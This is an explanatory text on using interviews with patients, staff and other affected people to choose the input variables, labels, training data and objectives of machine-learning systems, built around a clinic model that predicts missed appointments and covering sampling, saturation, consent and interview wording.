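# Using interviews with affected users to choose the variables, data and objectives of machine-learning systems

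## What interviews can change in a machine-learning system

In machine learning, a training procedure finds patterns in many past cases, and the resulting program applies those patterns to new ones. Banks use such programs to predict who will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, and clinics to predict which patients will miss their appointments. People decide which facts the program uses, which past cases it is trained on, what it predicts and how its mistakes are scored. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers usually make these choices.

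Affected users are people who use a machine-learning system for their own purposes or are subject to its decisions, whether or not they chose to be. They often know things that would have changed the choice of variables, data or objectives. Semi-structured interviews, which follow a prepared guide but let the interviewer pursue unexpected answers, are one way to learn these things. A patient might mention that no bus reaches the clinic before nine, or that the clinic marked her absent while she sat in the waiting room. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the first remark suggests a variable to include, and the second suggests that the attendance data contain errors.

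### A clinic that predicts missed appointments

Suppose patients miss a quarter of a small clinic's appointments, and the clinic wants to predict which ones they will miss. A developer gathers records of past appointments. Each record holds a few facts that the clinic knew in advance, such as how many days ahead the patient booked and how many earlier appointments the patient missed. These are the input variables, also called features, and x stands for all of them. The record also holds the outcome, y, which is 1 if the patient missed the appointment and 0 if the patient came. The quantity the model learns to predict is the target, and its recorded value for one past appointment is the label. The past pairs of x and y make up the dataset, D. Training produces a function f, the model, which takes the x of a new appointment and returns f(x), the estimated probability that the patient will miss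 it. Learning from examples with known answers is called supervised learning.

Training also needs a score for each error. A loss function, L(f(x), y), supplies it; one common choice is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. The objective is then to make the average loss over the n appointments in D as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

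Four invented appointments are enough to see how this works.

| Appointment | Days booked ahead | Earlier misses | Label y | Prediction f(x) | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 1 (missed) | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 (kept) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 0 (kept) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 (missed) | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The average loss is 0.225, and most of it comes from appointment 4. Suppose the patient in appointment 4 tells an interviewer that she did come, but the check-in machine failed to register her. This error can't be detected from the table alone. Correcting her label to 0 lowers her row's loss to 0.04 and the average to 0.075. The model's prediction was already closer to the correct label, and further training on the wrong label would have moved it away.

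For *Factors influencing repeated non-utilized healthcare appointments*, Aldadi, Robb and Williamson (2026) interviewed 20 patients and 20 staff at an 800-bed hospital in Saudi Arabia. Interviewees described false "no-show" records and electronic check-in machines that marked patients absent when they were present.

The label can also mislead when every record is accurate, because someone has to decide what counts as a no-show. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial model, used by more than 142 health care organisations, on 92,457 patients of community clinics in Texas. The study compared no-shows with all other appointments, so patients who cancelled, or who came and left without seeing anyone, were in the same class as those who completed their visits. The model's AUC, the chance that it assigns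 a higher risk to a randomly chosen no-show than to a randomly chosen appointment of any other kind, was 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. At some settings, acting on its predictions was still modestly better than contacting all patients or none. Under the outcome definition from the product's second version, the model ranked patients better, but that practical benefit disappeared. An interview could help a developer choose between definitions if it revealed, for instance, that patients leave after a two-hour wait and think the clinic failed to keep the appointment.

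*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (2025) reports a controlled study in which 20 people had to choose a proxy as a model's target. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody measures directly. When software recommended proxies according to how well a model could predict them, participants decided faster but tended to choose proxies that fitted the goal badly.

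Input variables tend to be whatever the institution already stores. *Machine learning approaches to predicting no-shows in pediatric medical appointment* describes a model trained on 161,822 appointments at Boston Children's Hospital, with inputs such as age, gender, insurance type and previous no-show rate. The Saudi patients instead talked about hours spent waiting for a parking space, taxi fares, and a husband who refused to drive his wife to the hospital. Patients also missed reminders because they often changed their SIM cards. A hospital could store the date on which each patient last confirmed a phone number, which would add a column to x. The husband's refusal is much harder to imagine as a column, and the patient might well object to recording it.

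The dataset D also has gaps, because it holds only appointments that left a record. The Saudi hospital closes a patient's file after three missed appointments in a year, so the people with the most trouble attending may drop out of the later data. People who never managed to book are not in it at all. Developers will not notice these absences by studying the rows, but a patient whose file was closed can explain in an interview why her records stop.

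An objective such as squared loss penalizes a false alarm as much as an equally large error in the other direction. If the clinic double-books a slot when the model predicts a missed appointment, a false alarm means that two patients turn up and one of them waits. Someone on hourly pay may lose a shift because of that wait. An interview could bring this out, and a developer could then account for it in the weights the objective gives to different kinds of error.

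An objective separate from L is often built into the scheduling software. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes schedulers that use the predicted risks to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, clinicians' idle time and overtime. Because historical disadvantage gives Black patients in the United States a higher predicted risk, these schedulers put them in the slots with the longest waits. One alternative objective examined in the paper removed this racial gap in waiting without changing the prediction model, at an efficiency comparable to existing methods. So when a patient complains about waiting, the fault may lie in the scheduler rather than in L.

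### Patients, staff and the client

A clinic's system involves the client who pays for it, the staff who operate it and the patients whose appointments it affects, and it is easy to interview the wrong group. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (Peng, 2023) describes a real project at the St. Thomas Community Health Center in New Orleans, which put its no-show rate at about 25%. The health center was the client and approached a small company, Streamline Data Science, whose technical chief chose the inputs for a pilot version. He left out protected health information because transferring it would have required a formal agreement and delayed the demonstration. The remaining inputs were mostly scheduling data: the clinician, the specialty, the place, the time, the date of booking and an anonymous patient number.

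Streamline needed clinicians' and schedulers' views on what the screen should display, and settled on the expected number of missed appointments per hour. Four appointments that each have a 25% risk of being missed add up to one expected miss, so a scheduler might book a fifth patient. Peng describes no conversation with patients. The health center already believed that work schedules, transport and weather kept people away, but it considered these largely beyond its control and concentrated on overbooking.

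Overbooked appointments rose from one or two a day to more than ten within about five months of the pilot's start, and the share of clinicians' time in use rose from 67–73% to 72–76%. Both trends began before the pilot, which used a simpler no-show rate instead of the full model, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the prediction works. These measures reflect the interests of the client and of patients who get an earlier appointment, since both benefit from a fuller schedule. Nobody reported how patients experienced sharing a slot when both turned up.

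Staff can describe the working day and the quirks of the records better than anyone, and they bear some of the stress when two patients arrive at once. But they are a poor substitute for patients when the question is why people miss appointments. In the Saudi interviews, an orthopaedic consultant maintained that young government employees broke a finger on purpose to get sick leave, while a male patient said the hospital had refused his request for a time that suited his job. Some staff thought transport was no longer a major problem because many women now drive, but patients talked of wheelchairs and of villages far from the city. Patients have reasons to excuse themselves, and some of the consultant's suspicions may be correct. Still, a team that interviewed only staff would have attributed absences to patients' motivation and probably had no variable for distance. Research on missed appointments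 also tends to overlook patients' views. *Causes of Patient Nonattendance at Medical Appointments*, the protocol of a Danish study, notes that work from the health system's perspective mostly describes patients by age, employment or ethnicity, and that few studies have explored the patients' own view.

### The 2021 proposal

In *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI*, Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues (2021) propose making interviews with relevant users part of model development, either before or after deployment. They think these interviews can inform the variables x, the data D and the cost function L. They argue from examples and report no interviews of their own.

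Qualitative work such as interviews may identify input variables worth adding to a model and variables that do harm. A model that predicts income from historical data is more accurate if it includes gender, yet gender should play no role when an employer applies the model to new candidates. A developer who considered only accuracy would keep it. Interviews may also help where a model fails badly. The Fragile Families study followed American children for 15 years, but research teams using its data still predicted outcomes such as school grades poorly. Interviews might reveal important facts that the survey missed, or might show that the outcome is hard to predict.

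The argument about the data, D, starts from the fact that developers of language and vision models commonly train on as many sources as possible. A model can learn different associations from two sources even if they contain the same variables (for text, the same words). Qualitative work can connect a harm to a particular dataset, and developers can then select or transform the data. This seems the weakest of the three arguments, because a person can describe an insulting output but cannot tell which source the model learned it from, so somebody must also run experiments on the data.

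The argument for using interviews to choose L, the loss function, is that they expose harm and dissatisfaction that designers cannot otherwise see. Designers can then write these into the function. Fairness researchers have done something similar with statistical parity, the requirement that groups receive a given outcome at equal rates. Interviews can also reveal that such a formula misses what fairness means to the people in a given setting. One of the paper's cases shows a limit of this approach. Qualitative research with ride-hailing drivers found that facial verification checks led them to pull over in dangerous traffic and to stop in dark parking lots at night. The face-matching model's accuracy figures don't include that risk, and changing its loss function would not remove it. The company would have to change when the app requests a photograph.

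Their list has no separate entry for the label y. Formally it belongs to D, but it is worth treating separately because some no-show records are false and the definition of a missed appointment shifts. A larger gap, which Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues concede, is that they gave no "concrete or explicit direction" for putting their suggestions into practice. They left the hard problem of turning a remark in a transcript into a requirement for a model to later work.

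In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) carried out the kind of study that the proposal recommends for Fragile Families. Their team held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families, and chose many children whose grades at age 15 were far above or below the prediction of the best available model. That model could draw on 12,942 variables from birth to age nine and reached an R² of 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The interviews uncovered facts missing from the data. For example, one girl who did much better than predicted had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each day, which no variable captured. But the team found no small set of extra variables that would, in its judgement, have greatly improved the predictions. Some decisive events,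 such as a father's death, came after the last measurement. The interviews explained individual failures and gave good reasons to expect more of them, which is useful to know before deployment, but they did not produce a better model. Interviews may improve predictions more in a clinic, since Lundberg and colleagues think that tasks with a very short horizon, such as a day, could be an exception.

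### Interviews, surveys, logs and votes

Interviews are good at finding kinds of problems and the reasons for them, but bad at showing how common each problem is. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) defines qualitative research as the study of the nature of phenomena, excluding their frequency. It cites an Australian study of why patients from Aboriginal communities came late to specialist hospital care or not at all. Interviews with patients and staff revealed that some towns had no bus to the hospital. Counting absences could not have revealed this, and a questionnaire would have done so only if its designer already suspected a lack of buses.

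If 12 of the 20 Saudi patients had complained about parking, that would not mean that parking troubles 60% of patients, because the researchers recruited people with repeated absences, mainly from four clinics with high no-show rates. Of 103 potential participants, 42 never responded to repeated attempts to contact them and 35 declined. Patients with a new SIM card are presumably over-represented among the 42. Interviews are also more reliable for learning about experiences and opinions than for establishing facts, so if a patient says she attended an appointment recorded as missed, that is a reason to check the record before changing the label.

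Surveys can measure how common a reason is once somebody has thought to ask about it. For *Reasons for and consequences of missed appointments in general practice*, a British study, researchers sent a questionnaire to 386 patients who had missed an appointment. Of the 89 who answered the item about forgetting, 44 said they forgot. Of the 81 who answered the item about cancelling, 24 said they had tried very hard to cancel. This suggests that a no-show isn't always the patient's choice, but the researchers learned it only because they asked about cancelling. Just 122 people returned a valid questionnaire, so the proportions are uncertain. A sensible order is to interview first and then survey a larger group about the reasons found in the interviews.

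Behaviour logs, the records that a system keeps of what people do with it, can cover hundreds of millions of people and catch actions that people forget or would rather not mention (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013, *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*). They reveal much less than interviews do about motives. Someone who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have given up or read the answer on the page. Logs also cannot show demand for something the system does not offer. A clinic without evening appointments will have no evening bookings in its data, however many patients want them. At the Saudi hospital, patients told the interviewers that they wanted evening appointments.

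Votes and rankings can settle a disagreement among many people by a rule known in advance, which interviews cannot do. Bachmann and colleagues propose them for most stages of development, including the mix of training data and the choice of training objectives. But someone has to draw up the list of alternatives for every vote. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines San Francisco's public schools, where families ranked the schools they wanted and an algorithm assigned places accordingly. Families could choose among 72 elementary schools, but they could not explain a ranking or add an option. In interviews, parents described how a lack of school bus routes limited the choice for anyone without a car or the time to travel with a child. The algorithm treated a family that ranked the nearest school first because it could reach no other the same as a family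 that liked that school best. Those parents could have said what they needed in a vote on bus routes, but someone would first have had to learn from them that buses were the problem.

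## Choosing whom to interview, when and how many

It helps to list everyone the system affects before contacting anyone. For example, a clinic can most easily interview the patients in its waiting room, but those patients came to their appointments. To learn why people miss appointments, the team has to look outside the waiting room for people who missed theirs.

### Listing who is affected

The interview list for the clinic's no-show model starts with patients and with the schedulers and clinicians who act on the predictions. It should also include people who never use the software, such as a daughter who drives her father to the clinic and may lose a morning's pay when a double-booked slot runs late. A receptionist who marks patients present or absent is writing the model's labels, perhaps without knowing it. People whose files the clinic has closed belong on the list too.

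In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. A woman they call Fiona had a contract as a content moderator but did not realise that her work was training an AI system. Katie, who labelled data on the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, stopped when a task required her to tag photographs of border crossings, because the result might serve a purpose she opposed. A list of the people a system makes decisions about would have left out both women. The definition covers the receptionist well but not the daughter, who has little influence on the model. Some designers use "indirect stakeholders" for people like her, who can be affected by a system they never interact with.

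The team can't interview everyone on such a list, so it has to decide which differences between people could affect the model. A useful test is whether a difference could change an input variable, a label, the cases in the data or the cost of an error. Recruiting by age and sex is easy because the clinic already records them, but how far someone lives from a bus stop may matter more.

| Whom to interview | What they may know | What it could change | A way to reach them |
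|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with several recorded misses | Transport, shifts, reminders that never came | Input variables | Letters as well as calls |
| Patients who dispute a no-show | How check-in failed | Labels | The complaints file |
| People whose files the clinic closed | Why their records stop | Cases in the data | Community groups |
| Patients who shared a double-booked slot | What the wait cost them | Weight on false alarms | In person, on the day |
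| Relatives who bring patients | Whose time an appointment takes | Inputs and error costs | Through the patient |
| Receptionists | How they record a late arrival | Labels | Directly, not through a manager |

One person can fill several rows. The team should note beside each row how many people it approached, how many never answered, how many refused and how many it interviewed. The Saudi researchers kept such a tally.

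### How AI projects find participants

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 AI projects that had involved affected people or other stakeholders. The projects more often recruited people who would use a system's output or who created its data than people the system was used to assess. Some left out a group, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers, because it was hard to engage and only indirectly connected to the system. Researchers usually made the first approach, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. Several projects published too little to show who had recruited the participants, or how. The 37 projects were chosen to cover a wide range of methods, so these tendencies may not hold for the field as a whole.

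Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers about their recruiting, and all five relied heavily on personal networks. Cold calls had mixed results. One interviewee said a colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without gaining a collaboration. Another still made cold calls because familiar contacts kept supplying people with the same interests. A third regretted leaving out a group whose inclusion might have added years of ethics review and other logistics, and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That seems right when the aim is to discover problems, since one receptionist can reveal a recording habit that affects thousands of labels.

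A partner organisation brings trust and contacts, but it mostly reaches people who already have some connection to it. Recruiting through two routes that miss different people is a precaution that takes little effort. For example, letters can reach patients who have changed their phone numbers but may miss those who have moved house, who may still be in touch with a community group.

### Patients, caregivers and surgeons on one model

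Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, with a median survival of 9 to 16 months even with maximal treatment. Neurosurgeons at Washington University in St. Louis are developing a model that predicts a patient's life expectancy and quality of life from brain scans and other health data. Parsons, Buckley and colleagues described this model to 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons and asked about its benefits and risks (*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, 2026). The table shows how many people in each group made certain remarks about predicting prognosis.

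| Remark | Patients (13) | Caregivers (14) | Neurosurgeons (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could improve understanding of the diagnosis or quality of life | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Patients might lose hope | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Predictions might be inaccurate or not apply to the patient | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Surgeons might rely on it too much | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Its experimental status is a worry | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Developers who consulted only surgeons would have heard a lot about training data but very little about hope. They would also have missed how much caregivers wanted to know about quality of life, which is a reason to keep it as a target alongside survival. One caregiver thought the family might have decided against surgery if they had had a quality-of-life prediction. A surgeon, however, worried that predictions could put doctors off operating on patients who would benefit. He had operated on a young man whose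 tumour had every bad marker and who lived for more than two years. The surgeon guessed that an algorithm would have predicted three to eight months, and that this could have come true if it had led doctors not to operate.

Opinions also varied within each group. One patient liked the idea that a computer would not soften the truth for her, while another said he wouldn't believe a computer at all.

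Interviewers asked only patients and caregivers whether they would feel differently about a well-established model, so the surgeons' zero in the last row means little. Surgeons also had 30 minutes each while the others had 60, which makes the counts harder to compare across groups.

Several patients and caregivers whom Parsons and colleagues invited were too ill to take part or too busy with treatment, work or childcare. All 27 participants were white, and all said they had strong social support. A patient facing the disease alone might hope to get something quite different out of a prediction. Parsons and colleagues reported these gaps, so the developers know whom to recruit next.

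### Before a design exists, at the prototype and after launch

Interviews held before a system is designed can still change what it predicts. Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, interviewed 30 health and social care professionals in Scotland and held group discussions with 28 patients and carers. They asked the patients and carers what it was most important to prevent. The answers included stroke, heart attack, falls and emergency admission, all of which the discussion guide had listed as prompts. Participants also named sepsis, seizures, declining mobility and mental health, and these answers are more informative because the guide had not suggested them. A team that had planned to predict emergency admissions could still switch to mobility, though someone would then have to measure it. One GP warned that risk scores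 would only burden practices that had no capacity to respond to them, and it would help a team to hear this before building anything.

The drawback of interviewing people before a system exists is that they have to imagine it. One patient objected to professionals using a tool of unknown accuracy, and no one can answer that objection until there is a tool to test.

With a prototype, people can react to a particular output. The clinic could show a patient an invented appointment with a 60% risk of a no-show and ask what staff should do. But the way a team presents the prototype affects the answers. Parsons and colleagues told participants that the glioblastoma model was 90% accurate for life expectancy, and they acknowledge this may have influenced the responses. At this stage developers can still change the display, adjust the risk level at which staff act and collect more varied training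 cases, but changing the target would mean redoing much of the work.

After launch, people can describe what happened to them and give dates the team can check, but some of the people the system harmed may have left. The clinic could change its double-booking rule within a day, but adding an input variable might require months of data collection. In the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues examined, most participation happened while teams were developing datasets or after they had deployed a system. If a clinic can hold only one large round of interviews, it should probably do so before choosing the target and save a few interviews for the prototype.

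### The chance of hearing about a problem

Suppose a share p of users has met a certain problem. A randomly chosen interviewee has not met it with probability 1 − p, and the chance that none of n interviewees has met it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one has met it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users who have met the problem | 6 interviews | 12 interviews | 30 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
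|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 93% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 26% | 299 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), where P is the chance the team wants. If a check-in fault has affected one in twenty of a clinic's 10,000 patients, or 500 people, a team that interviews 12 patients is more likely than not to meet none of the 500.

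These figures assume that the team draws interviewees at random from all users, and that anyone who has had the problem remembers it and is willing to mention it. If only half of those affected would mention it, p is halved, and the chance of hearing about a 10% problem in 12 interviews falls from 72% to 46%. People are probably least likely to mention embarrassing reasons, such as not having the bus fare.

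Interviewers rarely choose people at random. They usually use purposive sampling, choosing people who have some relevant characteristic. This can considerably raise the chance of interviewing someone affected by a fault. If the check-in fault has affected 5% of all patients but 30% of those with repeated recorded misses, interviewing 12 randomly chosen patients from the smaller group gives a 99% chance of including someone it affected. Purposive sampling can also reduce that chance to zero. A clinic that recruits by text message will never reach patients whose numbers have changed, however many interviews it holds. If interviewees nominate their friends, 12 people may have similar experiences and so provide far fewer than 12 independent chances of finding the fault.

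Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reject using such formulas to plan a study, because researchers seldom have a random sample or know p in advance, and interviews are not meant to measure how common something is. They also worry that the mathematics lends a false air of scientific authority. Their objection is a good reason not to treat 29 or 59 as a quota. The calculation is still useful as a warning against assuming that a problem doesn't exist because no interviewee mentioned it. Even a perfect random sample of 12 would have a 54% chance of including nobody with a problem that affects one person in twenty.

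### Saturation as a reason to stop

Researchers more often justify the number of interviews by saturation, the point at which more interviews yield few or no new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tested when this happens, using 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria about how people talk about sex and how honestly they answer researchers' questions. They labelled the ideas in the transcripts with short codes and counted the new codes after every six interviews. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them in the first six interviews and 100 in the first 12, and the 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more.

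The codes that took longest to appear were mostly uncommon. Of the 36 most frequent codes across all 60 interviews, 97% had appeared by the twelfth interview, compared with 82% of the 39 least frequent. Someone who wants to describe a shared experience would miss little by stopping after twelve interviews, but a developer may miss faults that few people encounter and that can still do serious harm. The percentages also exclude any problem that none of the 60 women raised.

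Hennink and Kaiser reviewed 16 such tests on interview data and found that most reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. Most of the studies had fairly similar participants and a narrow question. Finding themes that held across four countries took 20 to 40 interviews. To compare groups, Guest and colleagues suggest 12 interviews per group, which would mean 72 for the six groups in the clinic's table.

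Understanding a theme takes more interviews than identifying it. In one study that Hennink and Kaiser reviewed, about why patients stay in HIV care, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what the codes meant. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, likewise suggest nine interviews for finding themes and 24 for understanding them. The larger number is the better guide for a developer, because "transport" can't become an input variable until the developer knows whether the problem is the fare, the timetable or a relative who won't drive.

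*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one stopping rule, which is to hold ten interviews and then continue until three in a row bring nothing new. If interviewees are chosen at random, three interviews have an 86% chance of missing any given problem that affects 5% of users. The rule is better at showing that few problems remain than at ruling out a particular one. If ten problems of that size were still undiscovered and occurred independently, three interviews would have only a 21% chance of missing them all.

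Claims of saturation are therefore worth checking. Ajmani and colleagues say they reached it with three people from each of four roles, but if a problem affects a fifth of a group, three people chosen from it at random have only a 49% chance of including anyone affected. Parsons and colleagues had hoped to interview 15 people per group. They interviewed 13 patients and 14 caregivers, and defended those numbers by citing the finding that 12 can be enough. But some of the missing patients were too ill to talk, and interviewing more of the healthier ones would not have made up for their absence.

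Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to attempts to say how many interviews will saturate a thematic analysis, which looks for patterns of meaning across transcripts. One difficulty is that the number depends on the analyst. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that one researcher may extract four or five themes from a large set of interviews while another's codebook holds more than 500 codes. An analyst who groups fares, buses and parking under "transport" will stop finding new codes sooner than one who codes them separately.

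A clinic with money for 30 interviews might spread 20 across the groups in its table and save the other 10 for groups whose members are still raising unexpected points.

### Pay, consent and dependence on the institution

Parsons and colleagues gave each participant a $60 gift card, Kim and colleagues gave $50 and Ajmani and colleagues $25. None tested whether the amount affected who took part. A clinic could base payment on what an interview costs the participant in lost wages, fares and childcare, since otherwise it may lose the hourly workers it most needs to hear from. A partner organisation that finds participants also needs to be paid for its staff's time. A researcher whom Kim and colleagues interviewed recommended mentioning pay early, but noted that an offer of money from an unfamiliar organisation can look like marketing.

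Ajmani and colleagues argue that consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to be free of coercion. One participant, Katie, told them that most workers on Mechanical Turk click past long consent forms because "time is money". Recruiters had shown Fiona samples and described the job as slightly challenging, but she then had to moderate gruesome videos of a war in her home country. Another participant, who labels mental health sessions for an AI company, can refuse any session she finds too hard. Interviewers can likewise remind people that they may skip any question and let them withdraw remarks afterwards, and they can keep the consent form short. They should also say which decisions are still open, so that people don't overestimate their influence.

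Patients may find it hard to refuse a request from the people treating them. In the glioblastoma study, clinical staff at the university developing the model referred many of the participants. These patients might agree out of gratitude, or hold back criticism of a surgeon's project. In the Scottish study, GP practices sent the invitations but left it to patients to contact the researchers, which makes an invitation easier to ignore. The clinic could do the same, and could also use an outside interviewer, promise in writing that care does not depend on taking part, and keep participants' names from its doctors. Receptionists need the same protection from their managers, especially if mistakes by receptionists caused some of the false no-shows.

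Removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. Ajmani and colleagues published demographic details only as totals because people in neighbouring research communities could easily have identified some participants. Everyone at reception could recognise a patient from a quotation that mentions a wheelchair and a particular village.

Kim and colleagues recommend recording refusals too, since refusals can show which communities distrust the institution. The clinic can count them and note any reason people volunteer, but it should not press anyone for a reason.

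Correcting labels conflicts with confidentiality. To check a disputed no-show, someone has to open the patient's file. In the same interview, she may have admitted to skipping another appointment on purpose. That admission could hurt her at a hospital that closes files after three missed appointments. The interviewer should ask separately for permission to check the disputed appointment, and pass on only her name and the date.

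## Conducting the interviews and analysing the transcripts

The question "What features do you want?" tends to work badly with a patient who is helping to improve the no-show model. Outside machine learning, a feature is something a product does, so she may ask for text reminders. If the interviewer explains the term, she can only guess at what the clinic records, and will probably name her age or address. She has no reason to suggest storing the date she last confirmed her phone number. Developers of workplace software have a similar difficulty. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, note that people do not always state their needs directly. An analyst can find some needs only by comparing what people said with the tools and routines they work with.

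### Questions about things people know

An interviewer can instead ask about events and judgements that patients and staff know first-hand, and leave the team to translate their answers into variables.

| Kind of question | Sample wording | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A recent incident | "Tell me about the last appointment you couldn't get to, starting from the day you booked it." | Missing input variables |
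| One decision, step by step | "A patient arrives at 9:12 for a nine o'clock appointment. What do you enter, and what would make you enter something else?" | How staff create labels |
| Two cases the model treats alike | "The model gives both of these invented patients a 40% risk. Would you expect the same of them?" | Facts that separate the cases |
| The person's own record, or a sample output | "The clinic has you down as missing 4 March. Is that how you remember it?" | False labels |
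| Two mistakes | "You wait an hour because we double-booked you, or you wait two more weeks because slots go empty. Which is worse for you, and why?" | Error costs |

Asking about a recent incident ties the answer to a date. If a patient says she missed the 8:40 appointment last Tuesday, the team can look up the bus timetable, but it can't check a statement like "I'm usually on time." People who describe their habits in general may also describe the habits they would like to have. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed professionals about their use of AI, 65% said it mainly worked alongside them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's separate analysis of real conversations with its Claude models, the figures were 47% and 49%. The two samples contained different people, which may explain some of the gap, but self-description is another plausible cause.

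The interviewer should ask about an appointment the patient missed and one they nearly missed but managed to attend, because the model has to distinguish missed appointments from kept ones. If patients who keep their appointments change buses just as often as those who miss them, the number of bus changes won't help the prediction. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, used a similar pairing with university students, who described one time they needed help and got it and another when they needed help but did not ask.

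To compare two cases, the team can invent two patients with the same values on every input variable. Suppose each booked 20 days ahead and has missed one earlier appointment. One missed it because of a funeral, while the other works shifts that her employer announces two days in advance. A scheduler would hardly expect both to be equally likely to attend, and in explaining why, the scheduler would mention a fact that is missing from the model's inputs.

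The interviewer should show the patient her own record only after she has given her version, since an official-looking date may persuade her that she did miss the appointment. When the interviewer asks which of the two mistakes is worse, the patient's reason matters more than her choice. A pensioner and an hourly worker may both say that the long wait is worse, though only the worker loses pay.

Good follow-up questions can draw out a very different answer. In the interviews behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, some turned out to want more time with their families. An interviewer can use the same kind of follow-up to find out what a patient means by "transport".

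Guven and colleagues' interview guide moved from concrete experiences to feelings and then to general reflections. Their interviewers had instructions to ask one question at a time, probe for detail, rephrase questions the student had misunderstood, and avoid judging or leading the student. Asking "How were you planning to get here?" rather than the leading question "Was it the buses?" lets an interviewee mention a husband who refused to drive.

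### Twenty women build a risk model on paper

People can propose variables directly if the interviewer prepares them well. In *Just Like, Risking Your Life Here*, Datey and Zytko (2024) asked 20 women in the United States and Canada how a dating app should estimate the danger of meeting someone in person. Fourteen of them had experienced a risky, unsafe or harmful face-to-face meeting. Each joined an online session of about two hours, led by a woman, and could skip questions or stop early without losing her $30 gift card.

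The woman began the session by describing her own experience of dating apps, including an encounter she had found risky. She then considered how an imaginary user called Anna might use risk-detection software, which let her step back from her own memories. The researchers explained how such software works in general but withheld existing examples to avoid steering her. Finally, she saw three or four invented profiles, each marked as low, medium or high risk, and speculated about how software could have reached that rating.

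She and the researcher filled in a template with the variables, the possible states of each variable and a weight for each state. The risk score of a profile was the sum of the weights that applied to it. For group composition, one woman gave a weight of 8 out of 10 to an all-male group, 3 or 4 to a mixed group and 1 or 2 to an all-female group. Suppose she had also given good phone reception a weight of 1 and no reception a weight of 9. A mixed group with good reception would then score 3 + 1 = 4, and the same group without reception would score 3 + 9 = 12. If a total seemed wrong for the rating on the profile, she changed some weights. They ended the session by discussing which personal data she would hand over, or expect others to hand over, to make the model work.

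Many of the variables concerned the meeting place, and a developer looking only at profiles would probably not have thought of them. They included the presence of bystanders, the start time, the distance from home and whether the woman already knew the place. Phone or wifi reception appeared in 12 of the 21 models (one woman made two), nearly always with the maximum weight. The women also suggested data sources, such as visitors' reports of poor reception or a private profile that only the software could read. One woman, whom a stalker had once tracked through her public social media accounts, was willing to share those accounts with the software but not with other users.

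The women agreed much less about the people they might meet. The models contained 24 variables about the other person, most of which only a few women used. Two women treated education as a sign of danger, and others chose religion or political affiliation. The women knew that some of these signs were subjective. They wanted to adjust the model to their own judgement, see the reasons for its output and make the final decision themselves.

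Datey and Zytko warn that software built this way could reinforce stereotypes about groups that already face prejudice. They recruited only women who date online, so nobody took part as a person whose own religion or education might raise a score. The weights are also hard to interpret, because the researchers assigned the profiles' ratings at random. Random ratings were a good way to start a conversation, but a woman who adjusted her weights to fit one was partly explaining noise. A simple sum also can't express everything the women said. Several thought phone reception mattered most in remote places, but a sum gives it the same weight on an empty trail as in a busy café.

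The exercise produced candidate variables and the reasons for them, but no evidence that they predict harm. A clinic that tried it with patients could replace the random ratings with real outcomes, and ask for the patient's own estimate before revealing what happened.

### From a recording to themes

Analysis begins with an accurate transcript. Software can produce the first draft, but someone should correct it against the recording, since a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of what a patient said. Datey and Zytko treated proofreading their automatic transcripts as a first close reading and took notes on passages that echoed their own experience. Proofreading is also a convenient time to remove names.

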